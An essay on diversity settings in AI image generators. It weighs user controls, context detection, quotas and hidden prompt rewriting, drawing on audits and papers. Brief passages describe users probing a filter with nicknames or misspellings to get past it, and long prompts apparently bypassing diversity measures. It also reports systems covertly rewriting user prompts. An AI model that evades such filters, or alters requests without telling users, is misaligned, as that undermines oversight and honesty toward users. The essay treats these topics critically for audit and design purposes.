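The scope of a diversification setting matters because people's needs change within a single project. For *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025), Michelessa, Hurter and colleagues interviewed eight people, most of them artists or designers, about how they look for images. One wanted a range of ideas at the start and then narrowed the search by adding criteria. An illustrator might want ten different doctors to choose from, then the same doctor on every page of a book.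 An account-wide setting would get in the way at the second stage unless the user could override it next to the prompt.

Choosing the target is harder. Nizam and Davis let users pick equal shares, US or worldwide statistics, or their own figures. If users pick statistics, a language model looks up the group's make-up and returns it with sources and a confidence rating. In their doctor example, it returned 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other.

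Nobody has such figures for "a happy person", so the system uses equal shares of six skin types. It does the same for "a person suspected of a crime". Arrest statistics exist, but Nizam and Davis reject them as a target because they partly reflect how the police work. An option to "match the statistics" therefore needs exceptions, which the developer has to choose.

Targets can also differ by trait. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) aimed for 75% young and 25% old people while balancing gender and race. They trained this mix into the model, so a user couldn't change it with a slider. *FairGen* (2025) presents a method for making a generator follow any chosen mix, but doesn't specify which mix is fair because that may depend on the use.

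### Four pictures and two genders

Suppose 80% of the doctors a generator draws are men, and each request returns four pictures. If the generator draws each picture independently, the chance that all four doctors have the same gender is

0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴ = 0.4096 + 0.0016 ≈ 0.41

| How the system chooses | All four the same | Three and one | Two and two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, 80% men | 41.1% | 43.5% | 15.4% |
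| Independently, 50% men | 12.5% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Fixed quota of two men and two women | Never | Never | Always |

With the setting at 50/50, one in eight sets of four images would still show only men or only women, and the user might think the setting was broken. A quota prevents this, but it can only be applied to a set of images. Google's Nano Banana models return one picture per request, so the system would have to keep count across requests to apply a quota.

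Quotas also leave out small groups when the set of pictures is small. Nizam and Davis multiply each group's share by the number of pictures and round the result. For a set of four doctors, their figures give two White doctors, one Asian doctor and one from the "other" group. The Black share comes to 0.058 × 4 = 0.23 of a picture, which rounds to zero, so no set of four would include a Black doctor. If the group for each picture were drawn independently, 1 − 0.942⁴, or 21%, of sets would include at least one. The problem was smaller in their own tests, where they made 50 pictures per job for each target.

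In pictures of groups, a 50/50 setting could produce all-male surgical teams half the time and all-female teams the other half. Thirugnana Sambandham (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, reports that existing methods apply one correction to the whole scene, which improves the overall balance only by making the people within each picture more alike. The proposed method locates each person while the picture is forming and steers them separately. On two open models, it produced high racial and gender variety within pictures, with little loss of image quality.

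### What "off" gives the user

Turning a diversification setting off brings back whatever tendencies the model picked up in training, so "off" isn't neutral. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 13 commercial models on 75 job prompts that didn't mention gender. Each model drew one picture per prompt, except for ten refusals, for a total of 965 pictures.

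| Type of job | Men in the US workforce | Men in the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| No strong stereotype | 49.8% | 68.3% |
| Stereotypically female | 17.0% | 22.5% |

Contreras concludes that the models amplify stereotypes, but the figures support this only for the stereotypically male jobs. Pictures of stereotypically female jobs show a slightly higher share of men than the actual workforce has. A user who chose occupation statistics as the target would therefore get a more even mix of men and women in pictures of welders, for example, but a slightly less even mix in pictures of nurses, than with the setting off.

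An overall average can hide these patterns. Runway's Gen-4 drew men in 46.7% of all its pictures, which looks balanced, but it drew them in 96% of the pictures for stereotypically male jobs and 4% for stereotypically female ones. For Amazon's Nova Canvas, the figures were 64% and 37.5%. These percentages for each group of jobs are rough, because each is based on about 25 pictures. Contreras works for Aymara, the company whose software wrote the prompts and scored the pictures, but a human rater agreed with the software on 135 of 140 pictures.

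Image generators also have strong defaults when the prompt doesn't mention a job. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) generated 1,600 pictures each with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. The four prompts asked for a photorealistic picture of "a human being", "a person", "an individual" or "someone". Face-analysis software classified 93.7% of the people in Gemini's pictures as women and 70.6% of those in GPT's as men. It classified about 96% of the people in each model's pictures as white. At Gemini's rate, a set of four independent pictures would show only women 77% of the time.

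GPT Image 1.5 also gave very different results for near-synonyms. It drew men for 99.2% of the "a human being" prompts but only 27.5% of the "someone" prompts, so a user who turned diversification off would have no single default.

Both audits tested products as their developers deployed them, which may include hidden interventions. Google's Imagen 4, one of the models Contreras tested, came with a prompt rewriter that was on by default. Contreras suspects that Nova Canvas's balanced results come from developer choices, most likely measures such as prompt rewriting or filtering. If so, a setting that fully disabled those measures could produce more skewed pictures than the ones in the audit. Users could judge what "off" means only if the developer ran the same prompts with the setting on and off and published the results.

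### Getting the mix the user asked for

Turning the setting on can also fail to produce varied images, particularly if it only adds a general instruction. Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* (2026) describes a small test with 11 jobs, each in a fresh chat. With plain prompts, ChatGPT drew men for seven jobs and white people for nine. The tester then told it to avoid stereotypes and "common cultural assumptions". The article counts a woman in all 11 new pictures, although it also describes the line cook as a man. Nine of the people had much the same short dark hair.

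The test made only one picture per job and instruction, so it can't show how often this happens. A plausible reason for it is that ChatGPT couldn't see the other chats. Each time, it had to choose one person who seemed free of stereotypes, and it may have kept making the same choice. If ordinary code picks the traits at random and adds them to the prompt, the people will differ from chat to chat.

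Researchers have worked for several years on getting image generators to produce a chosen mix of people. *Fair Diffusion* (2023) presents an early method for instructing a generator about fairness. The method steers the picture as it forms, which requires access to the model's inner workings, so customers of a closed product couldn't use it themselves. The paper suggests using it both to correct the model's bias and to make pictures that deliberately depart from the real-world mix.

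Nizam and Davis compared it with their own quota method and with two others, on 30 jobs and one version of Stable Diffusion. The target was equal shares of light, medium and dark skin. They scored each method by its distance from the target:

error = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Here qᵢ is the target share for a skin tone and pᵢ is its share in the pictures. A perfect match scores 0, and a set in which everyone has the same skin tone scores 0.67.

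| Method | High-status jobs | Middle-status jobs | Low-status jobs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.179 | 0.122 | 0.087 | 0.129 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.077 | 0.009 | 0.170 | 0.086 |
| EntiGen (adds set wording to prompts) | 0.305 | 0.294 | 0.535 | 0.378 |
| Nizam and Davis's quotas | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.039 | 0.030 |

Fair Diffusion helped on average, but for low-status jobs, where the model already drew many dark-skinned people, it increased their share further. EntiGen did worse than no intervention. With its wording, 93% of the people in low-status jobs had dark skin, against a target of 33%. Nizam and Davis explain that captions in training data mention dark skin more often than light skin, so words for dark skin change the picture strongly, while words for light skin hardly change it.

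Their own method came closest to the target, but they ran the comparison themselves and didn't check whether the added words changed people's clothes or surroundings as well as their skin tone.

The same experiments suggest that a slider's effect may not increase evenly. With no intervention, under 2% of the people shown in high-status jobs had dark skin. At a setting halfway between job statistics and equal shares, 26% did, and at equal shares 30% did. Turning the method on produced most of the change, and the last half of the scale added little.

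### Tools that let people choose what varies

Varif.ai, a tool built by Michelessa and colleagues, lets users define what should vary across generated images and check whether it did. In their example, a user asks for ten pictures of "a kind doctor during a consultation" and adds the attribute "Ethnicity". A language model suggests labels such as Black, Asian and Hispanic. Another model sorts the pictures under those labels, and a bar chart shows that more than 80% are Caucasian. The user adds the label "Native American", presses a Balance button and generates ten new pictures.

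Varif.ai draws the labels at random in the proportions the user sets, so with a half-and-half target for gender, a set of ten images would contain exactly five women only about a quarter of the time.

The team tested Varif.ai with 20 people aged 21 to 33, none of whom used image generators regularly. Each made varied pictures of doctors, birds or cars, once by typing prompts alone and once with Varif.ai. Sets made from the original prompt scored 0.35 on a measure of how widely the pictures in a set differ. Typing prompts alone raised the score to 0.45, and Varif.ai raised it to 0.65. One participant who typed requests for diverse doctors kept getting crowds of doctors in a single picture. Varif.ai avoids this because it gives each picture its own label.

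The bar chart can mislead users. One participant saw brightly coloured frogs counted as green, possibly because they were sitting in grass. The researchers labelled pictures by hand and found that the true mix was not significantly worse where the software's labels were less accurate. A user who trusted the chart might therefore try to correct a set that was already right.

When the researchers in this study asked GPT-4o to write diverse prompts, the resulting image sets varied more than those of most participants. Varif.ai came closer to an even mix on the three attributes that participants chose most often, but nobody had told GPT-4o which attributes to balance. Control helped people get the variety they wanted, even when that wasn't the most variety possible.

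Some users don't know what to ask for. *POET* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds what a generator keeps repeating and varies it. The tool makes ten pictures from the user's prompt, then searches for the words that best match all of them. For "An ancient artist is composing a piece of work", those words included "experienced", "beard" and "apostle", because the generator kept drawing an old bearded man writing. A language model then writes prompts that change the repeated details, for example to a young male sculptor or an elderly Asian woman. The tool filters out results that stray too far from the request or look too much like the first set.

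Users also rate each set and pick their favourite and least favourite pictures, and POET uses this feedback the next time it varies a prompt.

Han and colleagues tested POET with 28 people from US colleges on tasks such as designing an advertisement or a superhero. Participants rated how different pairs of pictures were on a seven-point scale, and POET's pairs scored 1.9 to 3.0 points higher than the plain generator's, depending on the task. When participants wrote their own prompts, they were 0.6 points more satisfied with POET's pictures. They also needed 0.86 fewer rounds to finish, though that difference could be due to chance.

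In the last part of the study, both systems learned from feedback, and POET's users finished in 1.35 fewer rounds. This result therefore shows the benefit of varying repeated details but doesn't measure how much the learning helped.

*T-DIG* (Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026) lets users describe in their own words what should vary. The tool first shows ordinary pictures, and a user who likes them can stop there. Otherwise, the user describes the variation they want or picks a suggestion, sets how strong the variation should be, and chooses whether to get 2, 4, 8 or 16 pictures. A language model then writes a separate prompt for each picture.

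The team collected 405 requests from 58 people recruited online. For a scene of people at a table with laptops and books, one person wanted different laptops and camera angles, another wanted the people to be doing different things, and a third asked for different ethnicities. A demographic switch would have helped only the third. Most participants (89%) found asking for variations more useful than accepting the first pictures. Their ratings cover every kind of request, including dog breeds and art styles, so they don't show how well the tool varied gender or ethnicity.

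About half the participants found the strength slider poorly calibrated, with low settings too subtle and high ones too sensitive. The slider adjusts how strongly the team's training affects the language model, and that strength has no simple relation to what people see. A demographic setting could use a clearer scale, such as "about 5 women in 10 pictures".

Even a tool this open has a target built in. Khanuja and colleagues trained the language model with a score that estimates how many truly different pictures a set contains. For gender alone, suppose the scoring software treats all men as identical, all women as identical, and men and women as completely different. If the share of men is p, the score is then

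exp(−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p))

A set of four men scores 1, a set of three men and one woman scores 1.75, and a set of two men and two women scores 2, so the training rewards an even split. Someone who types "vary the gender" hasn't said whether they want equal shares or the gender balance of a profession, but the tool tends towards equal shares.

### Would people use the setting, and for what?

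One objection to offering a setting is that most people never change it. Suppose a generator draws women as 10% of its doctors with diversification off and 50% with it on, and that 5% of users change the setting. Women will then make up 12% of all the doctors if diversification is off by default, and 48% if it is on. Users who care can get what they want either way, but the developer's default determines what everyone else sees.

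None of these studies measured how many people would open such a menu. The closest evidence comes from Varif.ai, where participants kept 86% of the labels that the language model suggested, but only 57% when they were given exact proportions to reach. People seem willing to change suggestions when they have a specific goal and otherwise mostly accept them. A list of suggested ethnicities is therefore also a kind of default, and a group missing from the list will probably be missing from many pictures.

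Choosing also takes effort. Participants spent 10.2 minutes on the task with Varif.ai and 6.3 minutes with prompts alone. Michelessa and colleagues treat the extra time as a sign of engagement, since some people gave up early when they could only type. Someone who needs one picture of a doctor for a slide would see it as a drawback. POET's participants needed fewer rounds, probably because the tool found the repeated details for them. All these participants were paid, so they had more patience than an ordinary user might.

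A developer could reduce the effort by asking once, before generating the user's first picture of a person, and saving the answer. The question would be easier to answer if it came with two sample sets of pictures of doctors, one made with the setting on and one with it off, because users would see what each option looks like before choosing. In interviews by Barve and colleagues, seeing both kinds of picture changed one person's preference.

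Some users will choose stereotypes. One of POET's participants, designing a superhero to appeal to many players, said she would "probably pick one of the more male-presenting superheroes" because they were more familiar. Several people preferred a Western minimalist style for the interior of a flat. But two of Varif.ai's participants deliberately reduced the share of stereotypical doctors, one of them to "compensate for the stereotypical images". We can't tell from these studies which choice is more common, because Varif.ai's tasks called for variety and POET's mentioned appealing to a range of people.

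Users can already ask for a man or a white person in a prompt, and a setting would apply that choice to later pictures too. Nizam and Davis tested an extreme target of 80% Black people for high-status jobs, and 86% of the pictures showed people in the darkest skin category. A user could also set the target to no Black people at all, and Nizam and Davis warn that people could use the control to enforce "exclusionary preferences". Khanuja and colleagues also warn that users could request stereotyped variations, and their tool adds no safety filter of its own. Other people who see the pictures would have no say in the setting.

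A developer could limit this by offering a short menu of targets for the whole account and leaving unusual mixes to individual prompts. Users would have less control, but nobody could exclude a group from every future picture with one click. The developer would also have to explain plainly what each option does. The label for "Off" might read "Use the model's usual people, who are mostly white", if the developer's tests showed that.

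Settings that learn from behaviour need more care, because users may not realise they are choosing anything. POET has a language model look for patterns in the pictures a user likes and dislikes, including the age and ethnicity of the people in them, and stores what it finds in a profile. Someone who picks three male superheroes because of their costumes could get more men next time. A product with this feature would need to show users the profile and let them delete the part about people.

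## Can user control replace automatic context detection?

Diversification suits a request for "a doctor", because doctors come from every group. If a generator also diversifies the men who signed the US Declaration of Independence, it misrepresents a documented group, as Gemini did with historical subjects in 2024. Context detection relies on software to tell these requests apart, whereas a setting or explicit wording in the prompt lets the user make the distinction.

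No single policy works well for both. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-or-Fair*, proved this for questions that have *k* groups as possible answers, only one of them correct. If a model names the correct group in a share *a* of its answers, the evenness of those answers (Shannon entropy, from 0 to 1) can't exceed

[−*a* ln *a* − (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*) / (*k* − 1))] / ln *k*

With four groups and 90% accuracy, the limit on variety is 0.31. With perfect accuracy it is 0, and a perfectly even spread across the groups gives only 25% accuracy. This limit applies only to repeated answers to the same kind of question. A system can avoid the trade-off by aiming for accuracy on some prompts and variety on others, if something sorts the prompts correctly.

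### What diversity instructions did to historical groups

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured what happens without that sorting. They tested demographic factuality, which is how well the people in an image match the known make-up of the group or event. Their benchmark, DoFaiR, has 756 entries, 600 on race and 156 on gender. Each entry names a historical event, a role in it and the groups that filled the role. GPT-4o proposed the events and labelled them using passages from Wikipedia. Two people checked 130 entries and found about 93% of the labels correct, so a few of the errors attributed to the images are due to incorrect labels.

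The team asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to show the faces of representative people in each role. They then repeated the request with an added instruction that either called for people from diverse groups or raised the possibility that anyone could hold the role, whatever their race or gender. Software sorted the faces into seven racial categories and two genders.

One of their scores is the share of categories that a picture correctly includes or leaves out. If the real group was entirely white and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people, it gets five of the seven racial categories right, or 71%. The ranges below cover the two instructions.

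| Request to DALL·E 3 (race) | Categories right | Surplus racial groups per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| With a diversity instruction | 56.4–56.6% | 2.0–2.2 |
| The same, with "think step by step" | 62.9–64.8% | 1.5–1.6 |
| The same, with facts a language model recalled | 60.9–66.1% | 1.5–1.8 |
| The same, with facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 68.6–69.5% | 1.0 |

The diversity instructions made an already poor result worse. The plain request led to errors in about 2.5 of the seven categories, and the instructions raised that to about 3. Tossing a coin for each category would give 3.5 errors on average. The plain request may also have been diversified, because OpenAI's API rewrote developers' prompts for DALL·E 3 and sometimes added ethnicities.

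Wan and colleagues also compared results for the same historical group before and after the instruction. On race, 54.7% of cases grew more diverse, and 63.8% of those lost accuracy, or about 35% of all cases. On gender, 38.6% grew more diverse, and 68.1% of those lost accuracy, or about 26% of all cases.

These figures show how much accuracy a system can lose if it applies a diversity instruction regardless of context, but they don't estimate how often products make such mistakes. The researchers explicitly told the model to diversify a named historical group, whereas a developer's hidden instruction may contain exceptions.

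To fix this, they used software to search Wikipedia for who took part in the event, and a language model to summarise the results and add them to the image request. With these facts, DALL·E 3 depicted race more accurately than with the plain request, even though the diversity instruction was still there.

Asking the language model to think step by step worked less well. In one case its output correctly stated that only men had taken part, but still included a plan to change that. The researchers treat this method as a failure, but their figures support that mainly for gender, where the method got 70% to 72% of categories right, compared with 78% for the plain request. For race, the method recovered most of the lost accuracy.

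DoFaiR contains only historical groups, so it can't be used to test whether a system that looks up facts would still vary the people in pictures of "a doctor". A system that stopped varying people might also score well on it.

### What later tests and models have changed

In OpenAI's 2025 test for ahistorical pictures, DALL·E 3 scored 92% and 4o image generation scored 97%. Some prompts named historical groups and others specified a trait, such as "A stereotypical Indian person". Any variation in the expected trait counted as an error. OpenAI concluded that 4o had saturated the test, leaving little more for it to measure.

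A model could score high without understanding history. DALL·E 3 drew mostly white people from neutral prompts, so it could get the founding fathers right by following its default. The emperors of Mali would be a harder test. OpenAI didn't publish the number of prompts or separate scores for different groups, and it reports no successor to this test in its system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5.

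Small error rates still matter at OpenAI's scale. People make 3 billion images with its tools each week. If one in a thousand of those images showed a historical group, and 3% of that subset were wrong, the tools would produce 90,000 wrong images a week.

A test of context detection has to count both misplaced variation and missing variation. In *Beyond Overcorrection*, Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) measured both with DivBench, a set of 60 subjects. Twenty leave race and gender open (such as "farmer"), 20 have an assigned gender ("pope") and 20 have an assigned race ("samurai"). The team made 100 pictures of each subject with each of nine models. Most models rarely varied people where they shouldn't, but also varied them too little where they should. Adobe's Firefly varied people more than any other model did, both where it should and where it shouldn't.

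The team then tried several ways of adding variety to Stable Diffusion 3.5. Choosing traits at random produced misplaced variation. In the context-aware version, the language model Llama 3 filled in the gender and descent of a subject, such as a pope, several times, and the majority answer determined which traits could vary. Writing those traits into the prompt gave the best results on both kinds of error. So detection can reduce misplaced variation without giving up variety, at least on the 60 subjects that the researchers chose and labelled themselves.

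Newer products can also search the web before making a picture, as ChatGPT Images 2.0 can in its thinking mode. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) recommends its model for "historically accurate scenes". Turning on reasoning and search raised the model's rating for factual infographics from 1074 to 1114. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning about 56% of direct comparisons with the version without them. Google still lists factuality as a limitation and reports no test of whether the right people appear in historical scenes.

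Research systems show larger gains from searching. In *Gen-Searcher* (2026), an agent searches the web in several steps before an image model draws. This raised Qwen-Image's score on a test of world knowledge from 0.62 to 0.77, though that score isn't specifically about demographics either. *KG-FairDiff* (2026) is more relevant because its method looks up cultural facts and then rewrites the prompt for fairness. It accepts a rewrite only if fairness improves and the text stays close to the original. The closeness check offers little protection against historical errors, because adding one wrong ethnicity barely changes a prompt.

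Current models could make both kinds of error. More than 96% of the people in Balestri's pictures from neutral prompts were white, so missing variation is common. Yet *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) reports that GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4 usually mixed skin tones when they drew groups. Many historical requests are for groups, such as delegates or soldiers, and mixing skin tones could cause errors in those pictures. The study covered only software engineering, so this is untested.

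The language models that would detect context have weaknesses of their own. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 reward treating all groups alike. A developer who relies on such tests may build a detector that tends to miss real differences between groups. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had ten language models judge whether a situation justified treating groups differently before they answered. This worked best in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. But giving a model the correct judgement sometimes made its final answer worse. An image generator could likewise recognise a historical subject and still draw people who don't fit it.

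### Four arrangements on 1,000 prompts

As a hypothetical example, suppose users send a generator 1,000 prompts that don't describe the people to be drawn. In 100 of them, the context is fixed, meaning the subject determines who should appear. The other 900 are open, like "a doctor", so variation is appropriate. The generator makes an error when it varies the people in a fixed context or doesn't vary them in an open one.

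Always diversifying causes errors on all 100 fixed-context prompts and none of the 900 open ones. A detector that identifies 90% of the fixed contexts reduces those errors to 10. If it also misclassifies 4% of the open prompts as fixed, it wrongly withholds variation from 0.04 × 900 = 36 of them, for a total of 46 errors.

With a user setting alone, the number of errors depends on how people use it. If the setting is on by default and half of the users with a fixed context turn it off in time, 50 errors remain. If those users then forget to turn it back on for 50 open prompts, the total returns to 100. If the setting is off by default and users turn it on for only half of the open prompts, the total is 450.

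In the fourth arrangement, a detector shows its decision and lets the user reverse it. A note might read "We didn't vary these people because this looks like a historical subject", with a button to vary them. If half of the users affected by an error reverse the decision, 5 errors remain in fixed contexts and 18 in open ones.

| Arrangement | Fixed contexts wrongly varied | Open prompts wrongly left unvaried | Total | Total if users don't know the history |
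|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| User setting alone, on by default | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Detector alone | 10 | 36 | 46 | 46 |
| Detector with visible, reversible decisions | 5 | 18 | 23 | 28 |

The setting and the detector perform about equally well when half of the users turn the setting off in time. The setting performs better if more than 54% do, as could happen in a product for historians. But users have to foresee the mistake to use the setting, whereas a visible detector lets them respond after seeing the picture and the note. The note is especially useful for the 36 open prompts, because nobody can tell from one picture of a doctor that the system withheld variation.

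These totals assume that users reverse only wrong decisions and that the image model follows instructions. They also count a picture as correct once the system stops diversifying it, but the model's defaults may still be wrong, as DALL·E 3's were when Wan and colleagues gave it plain requests.

The result depends heavily on how common fixed contexts are. If there are *F* of them in 1,000 prompts, always-on diversification makes *F* errors and the detector makes

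0.1*F* + 0.04(1,000 − *F*) = 40 + 0.06*F*

Always-on diversification and the detector make the same number of errors when *F*, the number of prompts in 1,000 with a fixed context, is about 43. If *F* is only 10, always-on diversification makes 10 errors, the detector about 41 and the reversible detector about 20. A developer could then reasonably question whether it needs a detector.

One answer is that the errors aren't equally serious. A picture of an Asian woman in the German army of 1943 is plainly wrong, whereas a single picture of a white male doctor is ordinary, and only a long run of them does harm. With 10 fixed contexts, the detector is better than always-on diversification if one historical error counts for more than 4.4 missed variations. But a developer should also try to lower the 4% rate, which produces nearly all of the detector's errors when historical prompts are rare. OpenAI's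 ahistorical test can't measure that rate, because it includes only prompts where variation would be wrong.

### When users don't know the history

The last column of the table shows what happens if users know which subjects are historical but not who took part. These users have no reason to turn diversification off for a fixed context, so the user-controlled setting does no better than always-on diversification. The detector alone performs the same as before because it doesn't rely on users. With the reversible detector, all 10 missed fixed contexts remain, but users can still correct half of the 36 errors on open prompts if these involve familiar subjects, such as a modern doctor whom the detector misclassified as historical.

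Uninformed users can also overrule the detector when it is right. It handles 90 of the fixed contexts correctly. If users reverse a fifth of those decisions, they add 18 errors, and the total rises from 28 to 46, the same as without the button. If they reverse more than a fifth, the button causes more errors than it prevents.

Famous mistakes make this problem look easier than it is. *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024), a guide for viewers, includes examples of Gemini depicting George Washington as Black and Meta's generator depicting the founding fathers as people of colour. Many people would spot those errors, but far fewer know who attended the Congress of Berlin in 1878. The guide advises readers to check their understanding against other sources, but someone who sees nothing odd in a picture has no reason to check.

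A detector could supply the missing knowledge. If it looked up facts as Wan and colleagues' method does, the note could list who took part and link to the passage the detector relied on. Users would then have evidence for judging the decision, which a switch in a menu can't provide. None of these studies tested whether people would read such a note, or whether it would stop them from reversing correct decisions.

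### Documented groups, disputed history and fiction

User control can't replace detection for well-documented groups, because the users who most need an accurate picture may know the least about the subject. A pupil making a poster about the Declaration of Independence shouldn't need to know who signed it before choosing a setting. Detection is less reliable where the record is thin or disputed, and it can't determine what a fiction writer wants.

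DivBench shows how easily a detector could turn a disputed judgement into a rule. It lists "roman legionary" and "Olympic medal winner" among the subjects with an assigned race, although Rome recruited soldiers from North Africa and the Middle East as well as Europe. A detector built to match these labels would not vary race for either subject, and it would score well on the benchmark. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are only one option among many. If the detector's decision were visible, a user who knows about Roman recruitment could at least reverse it.

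Some historical prompts have no known correct demographic mix. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025), in *Synthetic History*, generated 30,000 pictures from prompts such as "A person listening to music in the 17th century". The prompt names no country, and nobody has demographic records for every activity and period worldwide, so the researchers used GPT-4o to estimate a plausible mix. They checked these estimates against statistics for education, farming and work and found an average error of 4.64, but those statistics covered gender and continents, not race. They don't present the estimates as a standard that pictures should meet.

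Turning diversification off wouldn't solve this problem either. In most categories, the open model FLUX.1 drew more men than GPT-4o estimated, including in cooking, where GPT-4o's estimates were mostly women before the 20th century. For such a prompt, the system might do better to ask where the scene takes place. If the user has no preference, variation is easier to defend here than for a named group, though the system should disclose that it had no reliable record to base the people on.

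Wang and colleagues distinguish descriptive questions, which have factual answers, from normative ones, which depend on values. Retrieval can help to answer a descriptive question, such as who signed the Declaration of Independence, but retrieved facts cannot settle a normative one, such as who should play the signers in a new musical. The researchers list Gemini's suggestion of Benedict Cumberbatch as the last emperor of China among failures to recognise relevant differences. Most people would probably agree if the role were in a realistic film, but a theatre company that casts without regard to race might not.

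For fiction set in the past, explicit wording works best. Under OpenAI's rule that a user's explicit wording outweighs historical accuracy, a novelist who wants a female pope in 1500 can ask for one, and a detector shouldn't interfere. A general setting would work poorly because it would vary the other characters too. But a prompt that says only "knights at a feast" leaves the choice open, and a detector may treat the scene as medieval Europe when the novel is set in an invented country. If the system showed its decision, the novelist could correct it with one click.

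The same rule lets someone request a false historical picture and pass it off as real. None of the four arrangements prevents this, because the system has done what the user asked. They also don't help people who see the picture later, unless an explanation is attached to it. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić cite research suggesting that people accept diversity in generated images more readily when the context is transparent and authentic. A caption such as "imagined cast for a new musical" would give viewers that context, but the person who shares the picture has to include it.

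## Why do developers keep interventions hidden, and do the reasons hold?

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have explained why they rewrite prompts or tune models, but none seems to have published a reason for hiding a fairness intervention from users. OpenAI's documentation, which a developer quotes in the forum thread *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*, gave safety and added detail as the reasons for rewriting prompts. A company could have both aims and still show users every change. The case for secrecy therefore comes partly from scholars of social media, who have studied a similar practice, and partly from inference. Trade secrecy and fear of political attack are plausible motives, but no developer appears to have stated them.

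A developer can withhold information about an intervention, the power to turn it off, or both. OpenAI showed developers who used DALL·E 3 the revised prompt but didn't let them turn off the rewriting. A good reason for refusing users an off switch may not justify keeping the intervention secret.

### A simpler product

Most people who ask for "a doctor" want a picture and don't care how the system chose the doctor. Salvaggio, a critic of hidden rewriting, accepts that rewriting spares users the work of writing long prompts. Explaining every addition would give them more to read instead. OpenAI considered delay and user experience when deciding how thoroughly DALL·E 3 would rewrite prompts, so similar concerns may have influenced what ChatGPT displayed.

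Simplicity is a good reason to keep the explanation short or put it behind a click, as ChatGPT did with DALL·E 3, where users saw the extra text only if they clicked on a picture. Simplicity matters even less for developers, because an extra field in an API response takes up no space on anyone's screen.

A product that is simpler for one person can be worse for another. In *I don't like my prompts being revised*, a developer complained that DALL·E 3's revisions took away "90% of the UX i'm paying for". In *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, another found a picture too elaborate and added "Do not revise my prompt", but the system still revised it. Both could read the revised prompt but wanted control over it, which more disclosure wouldn't have given them.

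### Rewriting for safety and rewriting for fairness

Secrecy makes most sense against people trying to get around a rule. Nicholas (2022) makes this argument in *Shadowbanning* about shadow bans, in which a social media platform hides or demotes a post without telling its author. If the platform told users when it hid their posts, a troll trying different misspellings of a sexist slur to get past the filter would know immediately which ones had failed.

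Image generators have similar rules. DALL·E 3's rewriting step removed the names of public figures. In Salvaggio's example, "Kim Jong Un" became "world leader". The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* calls this "a stealth moderation system". ChatGPT repaired prompts that seemed to break the rules by accident and blocked the blatant cases. If users could see that a politician's name had been removed, someone who wanted a fake picture of that politician could try nicknames or descriptions until one worked.

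OpenAI doesn't seem to have relied much on this kind of secrecy. It returned DALL·E 3's revised prompts to developers, and its documentation suggested wording they could add to make the system use their prompt "AS-IS". Microsoft's version of the service also had another safeguard. According to Microsoft's *What is prompt transformation?*, the service filtered content after rewriting the prompt and before generating the image.

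Telling users about diversification hardly helps them break any rules, unlike telling them how a filter treats politicians' names. A user who learns that the system added "South Asian woman" to "a doctor at work" can avoid the addition by asking for a white male doctor, which is a request that OpenAI and Google both want their systems to honour.

Fairness edits and safety edits are harder to separate when one language model makes both in a single step. If it replaces a politician's name with a description, it may also give that person a gender and an ethnicity, and a label listing those traits could expose the safety edit. A developer could avoid this by showing added traits only when the user hasn't named anyone. OpenAI was already able to examine the fairness edits separately for the DALL·E 3 system card, when it measured whether the rewriter added gender and race to the prompts that needed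 them, and in what proportions.

### Salvaggio's criticism of "shadow prompting"

Salvaggio coined the term "shadow prompting" in October 2023, by analogy with shadow bans. It describes what happens when a user asks for something outside the system's rules and the system appears to comply, but the user's words never reach the image model. Salvaggio also applies this criticism to fairness edits, but accepts that many hidden changes are harmless or even helpful, such as replacing a living artist's name with a general description of the style.

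The main objection to secrecy is that it stops outsiders from finding mistakes. Salvaggio found that DALL·E 2 would draw "men kissing men" but not "women kissing women", probably because the training data contained so many sexual images of women that OpenAI's safeguards treated the second request as risky. Salvaggio could notice the difference because the system refused openly. If it had quietly changed the prompt to two women talking, a user might have thought the result was due to chance.

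Salvaggio concedes that hidden prompt rewriting makes a system harder to game. But most independent research on closed models depends on gaming them, so the secrecy hinders auditors as well as trolls.

In *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o*, Ferreira (2024) had ChatGPT write short stories about pastors, rappers, judges and poets without demographic details, then turn them into 80 pictures with DALL·E 3. The main character was white in 72 pictures and male in 76. Every pastor and judge was a white man. Ferreira concluded that long, detailed prompts had bypassed OpenAI's measures for varying the people shown.

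Another possible explanation is that the pictures showed the model's defaults. OpenAI had removed the diversification rule from ChatGPT's instructions by January 2024, and Ferreira's paper is dated June. Ferreira prints one of the revised prompts, about a poet giving a lecture, and it doesn't specify gender or ethnicity, which fits either explanation. A dated public note about the rule's removal would have helped readers tell which one is right.

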